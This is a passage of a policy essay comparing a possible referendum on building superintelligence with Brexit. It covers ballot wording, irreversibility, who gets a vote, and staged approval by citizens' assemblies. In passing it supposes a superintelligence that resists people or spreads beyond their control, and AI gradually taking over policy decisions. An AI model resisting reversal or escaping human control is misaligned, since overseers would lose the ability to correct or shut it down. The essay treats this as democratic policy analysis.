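Sidley, Landemore, and Lazar and Pascal do not mention Brexit in these articles. The comparison here is an inference from the British record.

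A vote on whether to build AGI would be open-ended, much like the vote to leave the EU. A yes vote could lead to AGI owned by a few companies or run by a public laboratory, to AI that advises ministers or replaces them, and to income that goes to shareholders or to everyone. Sidley's blank ballot paper resembles David Davis's complaint in 2002 about asking people to vote on "a blank sheet of paper". Adding the word "safe" would not be enough, because two equally safe systems could leave very different people in charge.

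The winners would probably disagree about what they had won, as the Statement's supporters already do. Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio spoke of how to advance towards superintelligence safely. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". They can campaign together as long as nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. If scientists announced that they knew how, Bengio might be ready to proceed but Moore presumably would not, and each could say that the public had backed his position.

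In 2015, Parliament did not schedule a public vote on the exit terms, so when people asked for one in 2018, Leave supporters could say that their opponents were changing the rules after losing. The Statement similarly gives conditions for lifting a prohibition but does not say who would check that they had been met, or when. If the public approved AGI in principle and campaigners later asked for a vote on a particular system, developers who had invested billions since the first vote could make the same complaint as Leave supporters. New Zealand avoided this problem by announcing both of its votes on electoral reform in advance.

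Support might also change once people saw the terms, as it did when YouGov asked about rejoining the EU without the old opt-outs. Hardin reports no poll that asked about a prohibition together with its drawbacks, such as slower medical research or the risk that another country would ignore it. Opinion about AI already seems to depend on the question. Masley cites polling in which Americans say that AI helps more than it hurts with most of the things they use it for, but also that it is more likely to make society worse. Either side could win a referendum by getting voters to focus on the view that favored it.

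### Where the comparison breaks down

Before the 2016 vote, ministers could describe the main alternatives to EU membership by pointing to Norway, Switzerland and Canada. Nobody can list the end states of an AI transition that way. Some of the unknowns are merely unspecified, such as who would own the systems and which decisions people would keep for themselves. A government could settle its policy on these before a vote, as British ministers could have settled theirs on Brexit. Other things are uncertain, such as how many jobs would disappear. But it is largely impossible to foresee what a system more intelligent than any person would invent or choose, so a government could not describe this in a white paper.

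Britain can apply to rejoin the EU, even if the terms would be worse. People might be unable to reverse a transition to superintelligence if it resisted them or had spread beyond their control. Earlier steps can also be hard to reverse, because AI models are software and can be copied. Aguirre expects any level of capability that someone develops to spread eventually, and a government that withdrew its approval could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

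Parliament had defined the 2016 electorate in law, although parts of that definition were disputed. An AI transition would affect everyone, and no register of the world's voters exists. If only Americans voted and they chose to build superintelligence, they would be deciding for some eight billion people. Brexit also affected EU citizens, most of whom had no vote, but there were far fewer of them. Another country could still build superintelligence if Americans voted against it.

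Remain voters also knew what arrangement Britain would have the morning after they won. Vote Leave exaggerated when it said that no status quo was on offer, but the phrase fits AI quite well. Models improve every few months, and a vote against AGI would not stop this unless governments enforced the result. Aguirre's plan for enforcement involves caps on computing power, controls built into chips and a treaty that includes China. Both answers on an AI ballot would therefore need a plan. Britain would have stayed in the EU if it had never held a referendum, whereas companies will go on trying to build AGI if there is no vote.

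### How fast a ballot description could date

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. At Tier 4's launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

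If a government had introduced a bill for an AI referendum in July 2025 and taken 13 months to hold the vote, as British ministers did with the EU referendum, people would have voted in August 2026. An official leaflet written at the start might have stated, correctly, that AI failed at nearly all of the hardest problems in the test. A month after the vote, a model had solved nearly all of them. Lazar and Pascal wrote in February 2024 that existing systems were "undoubtedly far from AGI", but an official guide could hardly have repeated this by late 2026.

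A mathematics score does not show what AI will do to jobs or governments, so voters could have misjudged the score and still been right about what mattered to them. Even so, a ballot paper would stay current longer if it described conditions for AI systems instead of their abilities. "No system that its operators cannot shut down" would mean much the same after a year of AI progress, though people would still argue about whether a given system met the condition.

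Limits on computing power could also become outdated, because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. Aguirre's agency could lower its cap to allow for this, but changing a limit written into a ballot question would need another vote.

### One vote or a series of approvals

Dividing the decision into stages would deal with some of these problems. Aguirre suggests five tiers of AI, based on how many of three qualities are strong: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

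| Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; may need official approval |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Independent audits and an approved safety case |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off switch nobody can remove |
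| Above the cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The table shows staged regulation rather than staged consent, because officials would give all of these approvals. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the public could take part through processes in which a representative group of people, usually chosen by lot, studies a question and reaches a decision. At the lowest level, the group only advises a company or government. At the next level, its decisions are binding, and at a higher level still, the company or government commits in advance to holding a binding process whenever a particular condition is met. The rules would then require a second vote without anyone having to campaign for it.

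As Ovadya and colleagues point out, a decision can also expire, perhaps after two years or when a model passes a particular benchmark. The choice between the two can matter a great deal. Suppose a citizens' assembly had approved more capable models in July 2025. An approval that lasted until a model scored 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would have run out by September 2026, while a two-year approval would still have been in force then, covering systems far stronger than any the assembly had seen.

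Each approval in a series like this would be narrow enough for people to understand, whereas a single vote would have to cover everything from a better chatbot to superintelligence. People could also learn from one stage before deciding on the next, and the losing side would know when it could try again.

Permission would also have to lapse unless the public renewed it. If companies could carry on whenever the process ended in deadlock, they would have a reason to encourage deadlock, like the MPs in 2019 who knew that Britain would leave without a deal if nothing else passed.

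Staged approval would be slow and exhausting if it required a national vote before every important model. Citizens' assemblies might be quicker, but a few hundred people chosen by lot cannot consent for everyone else, just as a majority cannot. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against making decisions binding if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative.

A series of sensible approvals could also lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start. Rost describes how legislatures might hand a successful AI system one more area of policy at a time, each by a proper vote, until people had little left to decide. Voters who saw only the next step might never be asked about the end state, which is the mistake Parliament made in 2015. They would need a chance to vote on the overall direction as well as on each stage.

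The right to revoke approval would be most useful early on, while people can still judge what a system does and its developers can still switch it off. By Rost's argument, it would be much less useful once a superintelligence was running, so the last approval before then would need to meet a much higher standard than earlier ones.
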